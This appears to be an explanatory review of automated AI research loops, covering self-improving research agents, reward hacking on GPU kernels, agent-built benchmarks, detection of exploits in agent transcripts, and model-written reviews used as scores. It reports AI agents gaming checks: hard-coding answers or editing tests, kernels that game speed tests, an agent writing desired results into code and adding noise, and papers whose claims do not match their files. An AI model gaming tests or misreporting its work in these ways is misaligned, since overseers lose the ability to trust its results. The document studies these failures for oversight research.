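|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, average percentile | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

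The loop improved the starting agent. On ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the final version's gain was more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gains also carried over to stronger models, although with Claude Fable 5 the gain on MLE-Bench was too small to distinguish from noise.

The final version's lead over the human-built agent is less certain. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the lead is no larger than the measurement uncertainty, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent, so it was not a demanding comparison.

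A better research agent might also be better at improving research agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues used the version from step 47 to control the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. These runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent controlled the loop.

The researchers also measured reward hacking on 38 pairs, each made up of a graphics-processor kernel and a model that uses it in training. Each agent made kernels faster in isolation, and the researchers then timed the training of the full model. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but less than half of that gain carried over to training, or if the kernel crashed during training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

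This is encouraging because the grade did not measure reward hacking on kernels. But with 38 pairs, 32% and 39% are about 12 and 15 cases, and that difference could easily be chance. The fall from about 21 cases to 12 is more convincing. As in the researchers' earlier kernel experiment, the measure can count honest speed-ups as hacks. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speed-ups in isolation, because only those can count as hacks.

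Rerunning a winning method filters out lucky results, and a reusable holdout limits how much the search can learn from its test data, but neither shows whether an improvement has damaged something else. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents worked on several safety benchmarks at once and had to preserve the model's general abilities. Without that requirement, a method could reduce deception by training the model to answer almost nothing. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviours while largely preserving general ability.

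### Reading the winning program

Some problems are easier to find in the code than in the scores. The final version of the AIDE² agent includes a rule meant to stop it from choosing a program that scored well by luck. The rule lowers each top candidate's score according to how far that score is from the median. If the scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the penalty is half the distance, the adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.65, so the same candidate still wins. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the benchmark runs and found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

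The agent's new code also worked around a bug in one task's hidden scoring script, which made every test case fail if any single one did. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair rather than an exploit, and it seems to be one. But it shows that a rewrite could affect how the loop scored its own work. Part of the higher grade may come from the patch, and a harmful patch might have changed the scoring in the same way.

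Reading the code becomes harder as changes accumulate. Srikanth and colleagues say that their final agents are complex, and that it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are left over from earlier steps. Developers can find out by removing one part at a time and measuring again, as Prime Intellect did with its training programs, but this requires more runs.

Another approach is to make the agent explain its method well enough for someone else to use it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests a loop in which the research agent submits only written instructions, a second agent implements them, and the result is scored. The second agent would need clear instructions to succeed, so a person could also learn the important parts by reading them. The commenter hasn't reported testing this, but Bertran and colleagues' experiment supports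 the idea, since short summaries were enough to reproduce most of the honest gains but none of the large false ones.

### Can agents build the evaluator?

People did most of the work of designing scores in the studies so far. In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues tested whether agents could take over part of it by having Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's models, build benchmarks for research agents. Building a benchmark is similar to designing a score, because a benchmark needs tasks and a way to grade the answers.

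AutoBenchmark runs for ten rounds. In each round, the agent writes or revises ten tasks, and Muse Spark itself and the smaller Muse Glimmer attempt them. Low scores can mean the benchmark is hard, but impossible tasks and faulty graders also produce them. Five model judges therefore check whether each version measures what it claims to, is free of errors, is solvable, is useful and is sound overall. The next round starts from the hardest version that has passed all five checks.

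In one run, the version from round 5 had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the judges' check for solvability. The loop went back to the version from round 3 and by round 8 had a valid benchmark with a score of 43.5. The judges also found a benchmark that had left its answers in files the models could read. The leak produced very high scores, as an easy benchmark would, so the score alone could not have revealed the cause.

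Li and colleagues then varied how much direction a person gave before the run. Rebuttal Bench tests whether models can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 also attempted it, but the agent never saw their results.

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the topic) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
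| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction roughly halved the scores of the first three models, while a single sentence of direction hardly changed them. With detailed direction, Claude Opus 5's score fell by only about a third, and it still scored 84.4 on a second benchmark about recognising research ideas that have already failed.

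Advice during the run helped too. Progress on a benchmark about repairing faulty training code had stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues split the run in two and gave one half three instructions: use tasks that take hours, include the complete source files, and grade by testing how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with this advice, compared with 88.1 without it.

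These results support keeping people involved, but the comparison has weaknesses. Only one run had no direction, and its agent chose a different topic, which may account for part of the gap. The detailed version also added selected sources, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. And Muse Spark wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark, so its blind spots could affect every stage. Jason Weston, one of the senior authors, had already argued for this kind of collaboration in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), which calls it a better and more achievable goal than AI that improves itself alone.

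### Catching exploits in transcripts

A model can also check a finished run by reading its transcript. It has to notice that the run contains an exploit and then find the commands responsible.

Language models are fairly good at noticing when an agent cheats. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the tests. A model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report that a model judge caught 71% of hacked runs on terminal tasks while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. A small detector they trained caught 83% with the same false-alarm rate and cost about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript.

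A false-alarm rate of 5% can still create a lot of work. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain an exploit, the model judge would catch about 36 of them and miss about 14. It would also flag about 48 runs that contain no exploit. More than half of its alarms would be false, so a person would have to check each one.

Finding the responsible commands is harder. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test this, using 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning research tasks. A typical transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command that hacks the score. In 41 transcripts, the agent had hacked the score by itself. In the other 128, a model inserted an exploit into a run that had none and edited the later output to match, so the researchers knew where the exploit was.

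HackBench compares the commands a model flags with the correct ones. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are exploits, and recall is the share of exploits that the model flags. The combined score is

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a transcript has one hacked command and the model flags that command and an innocent one, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and *F*₁ is 0.67.

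The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision, 73% recall and an *F*₁ of 0.65. Muse Wonder, a Meta model, reached 0.61, and the other six models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Every transcript contains an exploit, so these figures don't show how often a model would flag a run that has none. The inserted exploits may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A model can therefore direct a person to suspicious runs, but it is not yet reliable enough to clear a run by itself.

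### When a model's review is the score

Some goals, such as writing a good research paper, can't be measured directly, so a loop might use a model's review as the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well such reviews match the underlying work in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write 117 computer-science papers. The agents reviewed their own ideas, experiments and drafts, and revised any that scored below a threshold.

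An automated reviewer then scored each finished paper from its text alone. The three agents, which had access to each paper's code and logs, also reviewed every paper, and the researchers inspected the papers and files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone (0 to 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers could see the files | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
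| Papers that did not match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged by the text alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher than the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. One Claude Code paper reported results on 87 test programs, but its files covered only 20. In a Kimi Code paper, the agent had written the desired results into the code and added random variation to produce the reported measurements.

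The automated reviewer was also poor at separating good human-written papers from bad ones. Papers that ICLR had accepted scored only 0.25 points higher on average than those it had rejected. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, but the comparison favours them because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

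A loop that relied on the agents' own reviews would have recorded steady progress. Kimi Code produced the worst papers, yet its scores for its own ideas rose in every round of revision, by 3.0 points on average, and 91% of its revisions to experiments also raised the score. Switching reviewers could also raise a score more than most revisions did, since Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.69.

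Longer optimisation against a model's judgement can create further problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which the score comes from a list of grading criteria. In one case, an agent compared saved versions of the model being trained and concluded that it was probably raising its score by using more and more stock phrases about empowerment.

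Giving the reviewer access to the code and logs helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that its reviews were still more generous than human ones. A developer can also turn some parts of a review into exact checks, such as whether every number in a paper matches the output files and whether every reference exists. These checks would have rejected most of Kimi Code's papers but passed nearly all of Codex's, even though 41% of Codex's papers had too few experiments to support a broad conclusion.
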